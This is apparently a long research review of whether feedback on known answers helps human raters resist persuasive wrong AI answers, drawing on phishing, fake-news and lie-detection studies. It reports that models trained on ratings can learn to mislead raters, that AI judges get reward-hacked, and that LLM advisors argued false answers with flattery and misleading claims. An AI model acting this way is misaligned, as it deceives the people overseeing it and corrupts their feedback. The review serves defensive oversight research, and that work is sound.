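The last row is weaker evidence than its 12,511 people suggest. Only 462 of them were untrained, so the 95% interval runs from a click rate about 2 points lower with training to one 3.5 points higher. That doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one at San Diego. Rozema and Davis found signs that training helped with hard emails and hurt with easy ones (p = 0.014), although they counted this as a negative result. There were so few untrained people at each level of difficulty that this finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

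### The more favourable results

At San Diego, people who finished an interactive lesson with questions about a sample email had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered one but didn't finish. This is a relative reduction, not a drop of 19 percentage points. People who finish lessons may already be more careful. Ho and colleagues argue against this because finishing a plain page of advice brought no such benefit. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may differ from those who finish a page of advice.

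Interactive training may also have encouraged people to report suspicious emails, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster by Rozema and Davis (2025), described results from about 4,000 people at what appears to be the same firm. Those with interactive training reported fake emails 37% more often than the untrained group, again in relative terms. In the full trial, the reporting rates were 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without training, a difference that could easily be chance.

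A reminder may help people as much as training does. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later experiment by Lain's group, embedded training did produce small improvements, according to Ho and colleagues. But people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. This fits the face-drawing experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, where gold items seemed to work mainly by keeping people attentive.

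Warnings at the moment of decision had a much larger effect than lessons. Lain and colleagues put a warning above the fake emails for two-thirds of their participants, again chosen at random. People who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, compared with 3.6% for those who saw a short warning and 3.3% for those who saw a detailed one. Participants didn't have to learn anything, but the warnings required software that already suspected the email, and a chatbot developer who could detect persuasive wrong answers that well would have less need of raters.

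Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and enough of them used it that the company could have spotted a new attack within minutes. One alert person can protect everyone else this way, but under majority voting that person can be outvoted. Raters therefore need a way to flag errors that doesn't depend on how others voted.

### Why screeners learned more than email users

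The screeners had far more practice than the people at San Diego. In three months of weekly sessions, with 150 to 300 images per session, a screener would have seen roughly 2,000 to 4,000 images and received feedback after each one. At San Diego, about 15,800 people in the training groups saw 15,332 training pages over eight months, an average of about one each. More than 40% of them never saw a training page because they never clicked.

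More than half of the visits to a training page lasted less than 10 seconds, and people finished only 24% of the lessons. Email users have other work to do, unlike screeners, whose job is to look for threats. Ho and colleagues think the short visits help to explain why volunteers in laboratory studies, who may spend 15 minutes on the material, learn more. Time may not be the full explanation, though, because people who had to complete the lecture at the financial firm still clicked about as often as the others.

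Signs of danger also vary less in luggage than in email. A gun looks much like other guns from a given angle, and all the bombs in the training study had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source. A false message about holidays need not share any particular feature with one about parking fines. Employers and their suppliers chose the trial emails in advance, so the results can't be due to attackers adapting to the training, although real attackers can rewrite an email once people recognise it.

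Changing signs were probably not the only problem, because people did not seem to learn to avoid even a near-copy of the email that had fooled them. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 fake campaigns. They estimated that clicking on one email and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, depending on the method used. With the method that gave the higher figure, the increase was about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive tactics, such as urgency or authority, and 11 points when it used all of them.

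This study was observational, and its estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. Everyone who clicked also saw the page, so nobody can separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Still, a successful lesson about those tactics should produce the opposite pattern. Pages that appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious messages did better, with an estimated effect close to zero.

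Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measured success. The screeners took a test in which they knew to look for threats, while the employees received fake emails during their working day. Phishing training also often looks effective when people know to look for fake emails. A fair comparison would need covert tests of screeners before and after training, or an announced email test for the employees.

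### Which job is closer to rating?

A preference rater works under mostly the same conditions as an airport screener. Judging is her whole job, she gets through many items, and an operator can give her feedback on hundreds of them and require her to read it. Wrong answers are much more common in her queue than bombs are in luggage, so the effect of rare targets should be weaker, though it could still occur with rare kinds of error.

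The material she judges is closer to email. A persuasive wrong answer may rely on an invented statistic one time and a false analogy the next. Even without a human attacker, training a model on ratings can produce answers that mislead raters, as it did in Wen's experiment. An error with a stable form, such as micrograms written as milligrams, is more like a gun in a baggage scan, and practice on many varied examples could well carry over to new cases. For arguments that take a new form each time, the phishing trials are the better guide, and an operator should expect little transfer until a test on unfamiliar arguments shows otherwise.

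## Does training against deception make people more discerning or only more suspicious?

Researchers have tested this question most directly with games that teach people to spot fake news, and they still disagree. People who play these games trust false headlines less, but in several analyses they also trusted true headlines less. Feedback on both kinds of headline seems to help, mostly by restoring trust in the true ones.

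### What an inoculation game teaches

The games are based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. According to the theory, people who see a weakened form of a misleading argument and learn how to refute it should be better able to resist the full-strength version later. In Bad News, the best-known game, players spend about 15 minutes in the role of a fake-news producer, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. They use six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Go Viral!, a five-minute game about Covid-19, covers three techniques.

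The games teach techniques rather than particular false claims, so they are meant to help players with stories they have never seen. A course that taught raters the usual signs of a persuasive wrong answer would have the same aim.

In the early studies, people rated headlines or tweets from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable) before and after playing. Ratings of false items fell, and the researchers concluded that players had become better at spotting misinformation. But one of these papers left the ratings of true items out of its main analysis, and another didn't report them at all.

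### Separating discernment from doubt

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five of these papers using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. To draw each curve, they picked a point on the rating scale, say 4, and counted every rating of 4 or more as a judgment of "true". They then calculated the hit rate H, the share of true items judged true, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of fake items judged true. They repeated this for each point on the scale and plotted H against F.

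The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. With straight lines between the points, it is

AUC = ½ Σ (H_k+1 + H_k)(F_k+1 − F_k)

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Suppose a player who never used the lowest rating before the game rates every item one point lower after it. Her average rating of fake news drops by a point, which the early studies would have counted as a success, but her AUC is unchanged because the items are still in the same order.

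For response bias they used a measure called B″D, calculated at each cut-off and then averaged:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more doubt.

Trust can fall further for fake news than for true news even when readers have become no better at telling them apart. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of true headlines and 56% of fake ones before a game, and 90% and 41% afterwards. Acceptance fell by 5 points for true news and 15 for fake news, yet d′, which measures how well she distinguishes the two, is about 1.5 both times. Most true headlines were far above her threshold for acceptance, so raising it excluded few of them, but many fake ones were close to it.

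Modirrousta-Galian and Higham combined results from eight groups that played one of the games and five that played Tetris or did nothing. The table gives the change from before to after, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Fake-news game | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Response bias (B″D) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

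The games clearly made people more suspicious. The evidence that they failed to improve discrimination is weaker than the paper's title suggests. These figures imply a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

The largest dataset, from 13,564 people who played Bad News online, did show a small rise in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the test items. The two true ones were obviously reliable and the three fake ones were ambiguous, so players could become more suspicious without doubting a true story. The dataset had no comparison group to test that explanation, but the same thing could happen in a gold set if the correct answers are all plainly correct, because a rater who has only grown more suspicious will then look more discerning.

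New data support the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students repeated one of the original experiments, with 353 participants in total. They used 24 false tweets and eight true ones, whereas the original had only three true ones. Among people who played Bad News, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true tweets. AUC did not change, and the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on discrimination as if it had one. In one of the four teams' results, however, the game lowered belief in false tweets slightly more than in true ones (p = 0.04). All the participants were students at one Canadian university.

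### Feedback brings back trust in true news

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, tested whether feedback after the game would fix the problem. The group included the two researchers who developed Bad News. In their first experiment, 191 people rated 12 tweets, played the game and then rated 12 new ones. After each rating in the second set, a randomly chosen half of the participants learned whether they had been right and which manipulation technique, if any, the tweet used. A week later, everyone rated the first 12 tweets again without feedback.

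Compared with people who had only played the game, those who had received feedback lowered their ratings of false tweets by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real ones by 1.03. The participants had never received feedback on those tweets, so they weren't just remembering answers.

Part of the gain may have come from people learning to give more extreme ratings. The software praised them only for rating false tweets 1 or 2 and real ones 6 or 7, which would widen the gap between the averages even if people got no better at telling the tweets apart. A second experiment, with 312 people in the UK, therefore separated the kinds of feedback. Telling people only whether they were right lowered ratings of false tweets by 0.35 and raised those of real ones by 0.47. Any rating on the correct side of the midpoint counted as right. Showing people the ideal extreme rating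 as well had larger effects (0.71 and 0.74).

Asking people to name the technique and letting them read about it had no clear benefit over the game alone. Their ratings of false tweets fell by only 0.21 more, which could be chance. Leder and colleagues suggest that people may have focused on guessing the technique instead of judging whether the tweet was reliable. Operators who want raters to label the type of error in each gold item should check that the labeling doesn't distract raters in the same way.

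Leder and colleagues then added short feedback exercises to the public versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Players judged four or five headlines, some misleading and some not. Those who rejected a real headline in Harmony Square got a warning against being too sceptical. The table shows how players' average ratings of separate items changed, on the 7-point scale, from before the game to after it.

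| Game | Feedback | False items | Real items | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | No | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News | No | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Feedback taught players to stop rejecting real news. Their ratings of false items also fell less with feedback than without it, so a test using only false items would have wrongly suggested that feedback made the games less effective.

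The gains in AUC were smaller, at 0.39 standard deviations for Harmony Square and 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 in three tests of Bad News. One of the 0.06 gains could have been due to chance. These experiments were also weaker than the first two. The researchers switched feedback on for some weeks and off for others instead of assigning players to it at random, and two of the Bad News tests had no group without feedback.

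None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game. *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) did test this. Its 282 participants either practised telling true headlines from fake ones with feedback, played the game Bad News, or had no training. The groups did not differ clearly in discrimination on new headlines. Visible gold is closer to this kind of practice than to a game followed by feedback, so the result is a reason not to expect much from a short session.

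### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Two large analyses have since used signal detection theory, the framework behind d′ and ROC curves, and reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. In that analysis, inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discrimination but made people more inclined to call information false.

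The size of these analyses can't settle the matter if the experiments share a flaw. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter on the dispute, Stafford's main reservation about Simchon's result is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If that group's fake headlines have unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to recognise those signs, and a bigger sample would only measure the same narrow skill more precisely. Stafford nevertheless moved towards thinking that inoculation works. He also points to a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found that people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false.

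The choice of items probably explains some of the disagreement. ROC analysis separates bias from discrimination for the headlines in the test, but it can't show whether the same people would do as well with headlines written differently. Most of the false items in these studies use the techniques that the games teach, so they are a poor test of whether the training helps people spot new kinds of deception.

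*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* hints that the benefit can be narrow. One inoculation, focused on accuracy, made people slightly better at judging false statements that favoured delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). It did not help them judge false statements that supported climate action, or true statements of either kind. The analysis was exploratory, so this may not hold up elsewhere.

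Inoculation without feedback may improve discrimination a little, but present evidence does not establish that it does. The evidence for adding feedback on both true and false items is stronger, though most of it comes from one research group.

### Training people to detect lies

Research on lie detection is more encouraging, at least for some kinds of training. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Training raised overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 comparisons that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by about 0.4 standard deviations on lies and hardly at all on truths.

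Training people to spot signs of lying probably made them better at telling lies from truths but also more inclined to call a statement a lie, and the two changes cancelled out on truths. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have done worse on truths, and if they had only become more discerning, they should have improved on both truths and lies. When the training taught signs of honesty instead, only accuracy on truths improved.

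Training on what people said worked better than training on their behaviour, such as gestures or tone of voice. Feedback alone had only a small effect. Similarly, a rater can check an answer's claims or judge it by its tone, although with a written chatbot answer she has no speaker to observe.

### How suspicion affects ratings

Leder and colleagues argue that a little extra doubt about true news does no great harm. A reader who rates a true headline 6 out of 7 instead of 6.5 still believes it. That is a fair point about readers, but a rater's marks are used to train a model, and small shifts in those marks can matter.

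A rater who scores answers one at a time can express suspicion by lowering every mark. If all raters lowered their marks by the same amount, the order of the answers would stay the same. If only some do, a poor answer can outrank a good one. Suppose raters normally give a good answer 5 out of 7 and a poor one 4, and a course leads some raters to mark everything 1.5 points lower. If one of them scores the good answer and an untrained colleague scores the poor one, the poor answer ranks higher, with 4 points to 3.5. A developer who keeps only answers with at least 5 points for training would also discard the good answer.

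When a rater compares two answers, suspicion can affect her choices only by making her follow a rule about style, such as always picking the plainer answer. The table shows how three invented raters would score on two gold sets, where every pair contains one persuasive answer and one plain one.

| Rater | Persuasive answer always wrong | Persuasive answer wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained: picks the persuasive answer in 80% of pairs where it is right and 60% where it is wrong | 40% | 60% |
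| Suspicious: always picks the plain answer | 100% | 50% |
| Discerning: picks the persuasive answer in 80% of pairs where it is right and 30% where it is wrong | 70% | 75% |

The suspicious rater gets a perfect score on the one-sided set, where the discerning rater looks mediocre, but does worse on the balanced set than someone with no training. If the one-sided set were used as visible gold, it would also teach raters the rule, and bonuses and dismissals based on their scores would reinforce it.

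Operators can use the same ROC method on comparisons if raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, which some preference datasets already include. A scale from "plain answer much better" to "persuasive answer much better" supplies the cut-offs. Among pairs where the persuasive answer is right, H is the share rated above a cut-off, and F is the same share among pairs where it is wrong. A rater who goes by style alone gets an AUC of about 0.5, however firmly she applies her rule. Operators can't calculate H on the one-sided set because the persuasive answer is never right. Early studies of fake-news games had the same gap when they ignored the true headlines.

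## Does feedback on known answers help people resist a persuasive AI afterwards?

People follow an AI less once feedback has shown that it keeps getting things wrong. There is much less evidence that they get better at judging its arguments, and none of the relevant experiments tested this after the feedback had stopped. Raters need to be able to judge the arguments because they usually don't know which model wrote an answer, so they can't go by its track record.

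### An advisor with a track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and gave their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", one conversation per question, and answered the question again after each conversation.

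The advisor was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for one of the two answers, whether true or false. The researchers told participants that the advisor might not always be correct. They randomly assigned participants to groups in which it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and was right about half the time.

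In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students had the same conversations without that feedback. The table shows how many adopted the advisor's answer in the final conversation.

| Advisor's record over four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
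| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The researchers had chosen final questions that participants were very unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Even so, 61% is a high rate for following an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. Those participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

When the advisor argued for a false answer in Experiment 1's final conversation, participants ended up choosing that answer 96% of the time if the advisor had a perfect record and 71% if it had a mixed one. Across all three groups, participants chose the advisor's answer no more often when it was true (76%) than when it was false (82%), and the difference could be chance. Their accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

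Without feedback, the advisor's record in the first four conversations made no difference to how wary participants were in the fifth, even though they had sometimes resisted its false claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

### Questions people were sure about

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 students and assigned the feedback at random. The advisor's job was also harder, because the final question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had conversations as before, while the others got only a one-line hint that named an answer without reasons.

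| Advisor's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Feedback more than halved the success of an advisor that had always been wrong. But when the advisor had always been right, feedback raised its success at talking people out of a correct answer from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each conversation group, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. An unbalanced set of visible gold items could likewise teach raters to trust polished answers even when they are wrong.

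Experiment 4 compared a newer language model, GPT-5, with human advisors. The 263 people who received advice were US adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. They were about 90% confident in their answers to the final question, but half of those answers were wrong.

| Final conversation | Language model | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|
| After a perfect record | 90% | 51% |
| After a mixed record | 55% | 45% |
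| Arguing for a true answer | 78% | 65% |
| Arguing for a false answer | 63% | 33% |

A perfect record made the model more persuasive but made no clear difference for human persuaders, perhaps because they often explained even correct answers badly. True answers had a clear advantage when a person argued for them, and a smaller, not quite significant one (p = 0.06) when the model did. This time participants' accuracy on the final question rose from 50% to 61%.

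The change in the final questions probably explains why true answers did better here than in the first two experiments. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the advisor's record gave no clue to whether it was now right. People who were confidently right were harder to persuade, and the model's estimated advantage from arguing for a true answer rose from about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their own answer to 17 points when they were 90% confident.

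In the first round of questions, however, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-reported expertise in the subject didn't predict resistance to the advisor, but people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Trusting a source and judging an argument

The hints show that an advisor's track record can change people's behaviour even when they have no argument to judge. Participants could learn that this advisor was usually wrong and ignore it, but that rule fails when the advisor is right. In Experiment 1, the advantage of true answers over false ones in shifting people's confidence was 37 points smaller after an always-wrong record than after a mixed one. This suggests that people who had learned to distrust the advisor also discounted its good arguments, although Jones and colleagues advise caution because whether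 an answer was true made no difference overall.

A rater who compares unlabelled answers from many models can't use such a rule. Often both answers come from the same model, in which case even perfect knowledge of its record wouldn't tell her which one is right. The mixed condition is closest to her situation, because a record of two right and two wrong doesn't help predict whether the next argument is right.

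In Experiment 1, the mixed advisor won 71% of the time with false answers, and the published figures imply about 87% with true ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, but the group had only 44 people and the difference could be due to chance. The difference also doesn't show that feedback helped people judge content, because Jones and colleagues don't report the same split for the mixed group without feedback.

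These experiments are a weak test of what people could learn from gold items. Participants received only four corrections, with no explanation of what was wrong with the argument. No condition gave environmental feedback, such as a lesson on the signs of a bad argument. Nobody earned more for being right, and each participant heard one side at a time instead of comparing two answers. The results show how persuasive a false argument can be, even to people who have just learned that its author is unreliable.

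Work on other kinds of AI advice also distinguishes how often people follow the advice from how well they judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 paper on ways of displaying advice, reports that people overrode an AI in 28% of the cases where it was right and 39% of the cases where it was wrong. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

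*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people moved towards a language model's wrong guesses, but less than towards its right ones. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave a guess by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they had some ability to judge what they read. But people who saw the model's arguments ended up with worse Brier scores than those who didn't (0.376 against 0.329).

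Even trust in a source can be slow to change. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether an AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change. Some people may have been rounding, or may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider.

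Warnings can reduce persuasion without any feedback on known answers. In two experiments with 3,208 people, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings cut the effect of an AI's political arguments by 48%. General trust in generative AI hardly changed, so people can become harder to persuade without becoming hostile to AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training also became less susceptible to persuasion overall. The researchers call for further work on discernment.

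### Experts and planted errors

Experts who know that an AI can be wrong still miss many of its errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this with *EduPanel*, a system that grades teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement, and could revise their own score. In the instructions, the researchers told participants to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but didn't reveal that they had changed some by at least two points.

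The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the errors that made a video look too good and 40% of those that made it look too bad. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The AUC was 0.77, so the experts could tell good scores from bad ones fairly well. But they had an advantage over most raters because they had already scored each video themselves and could notice that a 4 had become a 1. The researchers had also excluded 8 of the 34 planted errors, either because the experts' own scores were inconclusive or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The experts received no training or feedback, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show whether feedback helps.

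The experts didn't often revise their own scores after noticing an error. They did so on 21% of the occasions when they saw a planted error, and on 17% of the occasions when the AI was right. Keeping the first score is reasonable if it was sound, but an operator who looks only at final scores will miss many of the experts' doubts. Dong and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a reason for further review.

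There were some errors that none of the experts caught. For example, one biology video said that DNA replication happens during the first stage of cell division, but it happens earlier. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, though one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI caught the mistake. Feedback on other videos probably wouldn't have helped the experts with this one unless it happened to teach them when DNA replicates.

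*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) suggests going further than planted errors by training monitors on questions with known answers, so that they learn which signs go with arguments for a wrong answer. The paper doesn't specify whether the monitors would be people or software, and it doesn't test the idea. In a preliminary trial it reports, language-model judges could generally spot manipulation on factual questions when they had the source documents, but not when they saw only the argument. If people are similar, knowing the signs won't be enough for a rater who has nothing to check the answer against.

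### After the feedback stops

The strongest evidence that people can learn to judge AI advice comes from a puzzle experiment in which feedback continued throughout. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports that people who received a bonus and feedback rejected more of the AI's wrong advice and accepted slightly more of its right advice.

| When participants consulted the AI | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
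|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 88% | 92% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80% | 58% |

By these averages, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. They had also become better at the puzzles: on a puzzle without the AI, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the other group. Much of their resistance may therefore have come from working out the answer themselves, which raters can do only when they have the time and knowledge.

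Milička's Czech participants, who learned to recognise machine-written passages, also received feedback up to the last pair. Neither study shows what people would do a week later if they no longer expected corrections.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tests people after feedback ends, but it doesn't test whether they resist wrong advice. In the experiment, 300 beginners judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each, practised with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then judged new images without feedback or AI predictions. Accuracy started near 69% and rose by 3 or 4 percentage points whichever way the AI displayed its predictions.

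Only the group that had seen unaltered, rather cautious probabilities became better calibrated, mainly by giving fewer extreme answers. Its discrimination didn't clearly improve more than the other groups' did. Everyone received the feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment what the feedback contributed. But the result resembles those of the older calibration studies, in which people adjusted their confidence much more easily than their choices.

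Help from an AI may even leave people worse at judging alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they classified news items as real or fake and discussed them with an AI. They did 21% better with its help, but when they judged new items without it, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study had no comparison group, so tiredness or harder items could explain the decline.

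Trattner (2026) argues in *Verification Learning Theory* that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves before they see the explanation, so a correct explanation might not be enough. Someone who trusts an AI can copy its verdict, read why it was right and remember little. His example is a claim that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise, supported only by a trial in trained athletes. A person can copy the verdict "insufficient evidence" without thinking, but to say which change to the trial would alter that verdict, they have to notice who took part.

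An operator could put the same kind of question into a visible gold item. After the disease example, the rater might have to say what would make the 95% answer correct, which is that about half of the people tested have the disease. A rater who only remembers that polished answers can be wrong couldn't work that out. Trattner has simulated his theory but not tested it on people, and he notes that it doesn't explain how people recognise which rule applies to a new claim. This is a serious gap for rating, because nobody tells the rater what kind of error to look for.

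Some evidence supports making people think instead of showing them their scores. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing people how their performance compared with the AI's brought no improvement.

According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proper test of lasting benefit would need new claims, no help from the AI, a delay after training, and a comparison group that did something else, such as practising without AI. Shaw and Nave's procedure would come close if some participants received only the bonus, others received only the feedback, and everyone returned a week later to work on different problems without the bonus or feedback.

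### Errors that change as the model trains

When raters learn to catch one kind of error, other kinds may replace it, because training on their ratings makes a model produce more of what they accept. If they reject invented statistics but still accept false analogies, wrong answers that rely on false analogies will earn higher rewards, and the model will write more of them. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive.

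Suppose that 80% of a model's wrong answers contain an invented statistic and 20% a false analogy. After training with visible gold, raters accept 20% of the answers with invented statistics and 60% of those with false analogies. The developer keeps the answers that raters accept and trains the next version to produce answers in the same proportions, while the raters stay the same.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answers with an invented statistic | Wrong answers with a false analogy | Wrong answers that raters catch | Catch rate on the original gold set |
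|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 72% | 72% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% | 63% | 72% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% | 52% | 72% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | 45% | 72% |

The last column stays the same because the gold set still contains the first model's errors. An operator who watched only that column would think the raters were still catching errors as well as before.

If half of all answers were wrong at the start and raters accept 90% of right answers, the training in this example still cuts the share of wrong answers to about 6% after three rounds. But most of the remaining wrong answers are the kind that raters miss. And if the model never finds the right answer to a question, training can only make its wrong answers more acceptable to raters.

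Something similar happens with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts became less accurate as a model trained against it. When the researchers weakened the judge, the decline was slower if a second model criticised the answer and the first model replied. Unlike a fixed list of warning signs, a critic can respond to whatever error the current answer contains. This result does not show whether the same help would keep human raters accurate. In Wen's study, too, the trained model's wrong answers differed from its predecessor's, although the set-up had pushed the model towards sounding right.

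The signs of a false argument can also change when a developer releases a new model. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. GPT-4.5 used flattery in 40% of conversations, compared with 8% for GPT-5 on the same questions. GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of its arguments for false answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Learning to distrust flattery would therefore have helped a rater little against GPT-5. Nobody has shown that ratings caused the change in tactics.

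### What it costs to refresh a gold set

An operator can reply that the gold set doesn't have to stay fixed. Experts can look for new failures among the answers raters accepted and add them to the queue. Programmatic gold can then generate many items from each failure.

Finding errors takes more expert time as the model improves. In the example above, about 24% of the answers that raters accept are wrong at the start, so an expert would have to check roughly 170 of them to find 40 errors. After three rounds, only about 4% are wrong, and finding 40 errors takes about 1,000 checks. At ten minutes per check, that is nearly 170 hours instead of 28. If the expert noticed only 44% of the errors, as Dong's experts did with planted errors, the search would take about 2,300 checks.

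When a calculation or a test settles the answer, software can check it much more cheaply. But a developer with such a check can often train the model on it directly, and so needs raters less. Gold items are most valuable for questions that are expensive to check.

Refreshing gold items also takes time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that human labels are expensive and that developers usually collect them separately from training, so the labels increasingly describe answers from an older version of the model. Refreshed gold items may also be out of date by the time they are used, because experts must first find the new error, confirm the right answer and write equally persuasive correct answers to go with it, and raters must then practise on the new items.

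Replacing every item at once would make the scores hard to interpret, because the new items might be easier or harder, as with the phishing emails. Keeping some old items gives the operator a fixed comparison that shows whether raters have started to accept errors they used to catch.

Before teaching raters about new AI failures, the operator can also plant them as hidden gold items, alongside persuasive right answers, to test whether earlier training carries over to an error the raters haven't seen. After showing raters the answers, the operator can use those items to teach the new error, but no longer to test for transfer.
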